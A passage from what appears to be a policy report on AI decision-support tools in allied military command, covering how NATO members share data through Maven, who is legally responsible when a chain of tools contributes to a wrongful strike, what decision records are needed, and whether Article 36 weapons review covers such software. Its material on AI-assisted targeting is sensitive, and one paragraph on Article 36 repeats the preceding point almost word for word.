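Coordination is harder among allies, who have different secrets, suppliers and laws. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the alliance had installed it at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and its joint command in the Netherlands. The joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was to follow that spring. Vice Admiral James Morley, the Norfolk command's deputy commander, said NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and had to be careful about how data went in and came out.

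Buying the same platform doesn't give everyone the same information, because each NATO member decides what to share with the alliance. A Norwegian officer at a NATO headquarters may see less than an American officer using the US version of Maven, and less about some places than a colleague in Oslo.

Software can check automatically what each ally may see. NATO has standard labels for how secret a piece of information is and who may receive it, and a program can compare the label with the reader's nationality and clearance. This works well for single reports but badly for summaries, because a program designed to be cautious gives a summary the strictest label of any report it used. If an ally may see 90 percent of reports, and a summary draws on ten chosen at random, the chance that the ally may see the summary is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A better method is to remove the restricted reports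 first and write a separate summary from the rest. The ally then gets a summary every time, though staff must check that the missing reports don't make it misleading.

If a language model removes the secret passages from a document, reviewers have to check for passages it cut needlessly as well as secrets it missed. If the model cuts too much, an ally may not receive a warning it needs, and nobody at the sending headquarters will notice.

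The US Air Force's DASH experiments avoided this problem by using unclassified data. Henley quotes Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron helped run them, as saying the classification was kept low so that allies could take part. In DASH 3, Canadian and British operators used the same tools as the Americans, which is a good way to find out whether a screen makes sense to people trained elsewhere. The experiments can't show how the tools would work in a war where each country withheld part of its data.

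National governments still choose systems for their own forces, and European countries had made different choices by the start of 2026. Britain announced a defence partnership with Palantir in September 2025. France had turned to its own companies, Thales and Atos, to develop a military data platform called Artemis.IA.

A common US platform gives allied staffs similar screens and training and an easier connection to American forces. It also makes them depend on decisions in Washington. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's model out of its systems because of an American contract dispute, and an ally relying on the same arrangement would have had little say. A national supplier gives a government more control, but small countries may struggle to pay for one, and somebody has to connect each national system to the others.

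Common definitions matter more than a common supplier, both within one force and among allies, but allies also have to agree on release labels. For small members, using NATO's version while keeping their own data in a portable format seems like a reasonable compromise.

### Who is responsible

Suppose the fuel convoy from the earlier example crosses the cracked bridge, which collapses and kills two drivers. It may be true that the tool's software worked correctly on the data it received, as its supplier says, and that the integrator, the company that connected the systems, delivered the bridge records every six hours, as the contract required. It may also be true that the engineers had updated their record within minutes, the analyst at the corps saw no warning, the lawyer had no reason to object, and the commander approved a plan that everyone had cleared.

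When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. After the Black Hawk accident of 1994, the Air Force tried only one officer from the radar aircraft that was supposed to control the area, and no one else. The court-martial acquitted him.

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever tools they use. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A commander can delegate checking to analysts and software but keeps this duty. Wilcox and Metcalf reach the same conclusion from doctrine, writing that "the commander is still responsible for execution."

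A commander can be responsible for a decision without being guilty of a crime. Courts judge commanders on what they knew or should have found out at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, over the devastation of northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. A chain of tools that hides the uncertainty in its results could give a commander the same defence. Under a related doctrine, command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. This doctrine is hard to apply to software errors, because a program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

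A commander who received a warning is in a weaker position than one who didn't. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong if commanders had time to act on the warnings they reportedly received. Officials told The New York Times that the mistake probably reflected human error and not new technology. They may be right, but their explanation doesn't identify who made the error or why the system made it easy to make. Orenstein argues in *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) that the law of armed conflict requires learning and reform after such a strike, which punishing one commander wouldn't achieve.

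Suppliers are well protected from liability, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A language model that its supplier changes every few weeks seems unlikely to meet precise specifications, so the protection may be weaker for such products. Until courts decide this question, buyers should require suppliers by contract to report known faults promptly and help with investigations.

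### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

The main objection to the law's answer is that investigators can't tell a careless commander from one whom the system misled if nobody can reconstruct how the decision was made. If six tools each change once a month, an investigator who arrives six months later will find that each has changed about six times. Even an unchanged language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Because the Pentagon has removed Claude, anyone examining how staff used it early in the Iran war needs a record of the answers it gave at the time.

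The force therefore has to save what each part of the chain did when it did it.

| Part of the chain | What it controls | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model and its updates | Version in use, known faults, warnings to the buyer |
| Integrator | Connections and instructions | What each tool received and passed on |
| Data owner | The underlying records | Who last changed an entry, and when somebody last checked it |
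| Analyst | Interpretation | Sources opened, doubts raised |
| Lawyer | Legal advice | The facts on which the advice relied |
| Commander | The decision | Options and warnings seen, and the reason for the choice |

With these records, an investigator could quickly establish what happened in the bridge case. The integrator's log would show that the corps tool used bridge data from 09:00, and the engineers' entry would show the change at 10:00. The investigator would then need to find out who had decided, months earlier, to accept a six-hour delay for safety information.

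A log of recommendations is cheap to store. If a headquarters receives 1,200 a day and saves five megabytes for each, it needs about 2.2 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Securing the log costs more, because an enemy who obtained it could learn how the headquarters makes decisions. The early prototype of the US Army's NGC2 kept no log of what users did, so forces can't assume that a new system will keep one.

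Records can also distort behaviour. Headquarters, for example, reprimanded Svechin in writing to protect itself. Officers who expect an investigation may write with the investigators in mind and spend less time thinking. Software should therefore save most information automatically and prompt for a written reason only when someone overrides a warning or approves an unusually risky plan. An office outside the chain of command should keep a copy, so that nobody can edit it afterwards.

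### Whether decision software needs legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether this kind of review covers software that only advises.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. On a narrow reading, this duty doesn't cover a planning tool, because the tool can't injure anyone and armed forces have never sent maps or radios for weapons review. On a broader reading, the duty can cover a tool because of its part in an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published a guide to these reviews in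 2006 that covers whole weapon systems and how forces use them. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that decision support systems can fall under Article 36 even though they are not weapons. The ICRC also maintains that such tools may inform their users' legal judgements but must not replace them.

The broader reading is more convincing for tools whose output leads directly to an attack. If a tool's errors determine what a weapon hits, reviewing only the weapon misses the most likely cause of an unlawful strike. The same reading gives little reason to review a program that schedules fuel deliveries or formats orders. Sorting tools by use is difficult, however, because uses change. Maven began as software for analysing drone video and now passes fire orders to artillery units. A lawyer who had reasonably exempted it from review in 2017 would have needed to reconsider that decision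 several times since.

Article 36 reviews also suit products that stay the same. Under the ICRC's guide, a modification that changes how a weapon works should prompt a new review, but no legal office can repeat a full review every few weeks. Lawyers could instead review the whole chain for a stated use and set limits within which suppliers may update it, such as a maximum error rate on a fixed set of cases involving schools and hospitals. A new use, a new type of data or a failed test would require another review. They would need the results of end-to-end tests to do this, so they should help choose the test cases before the force buys anything.
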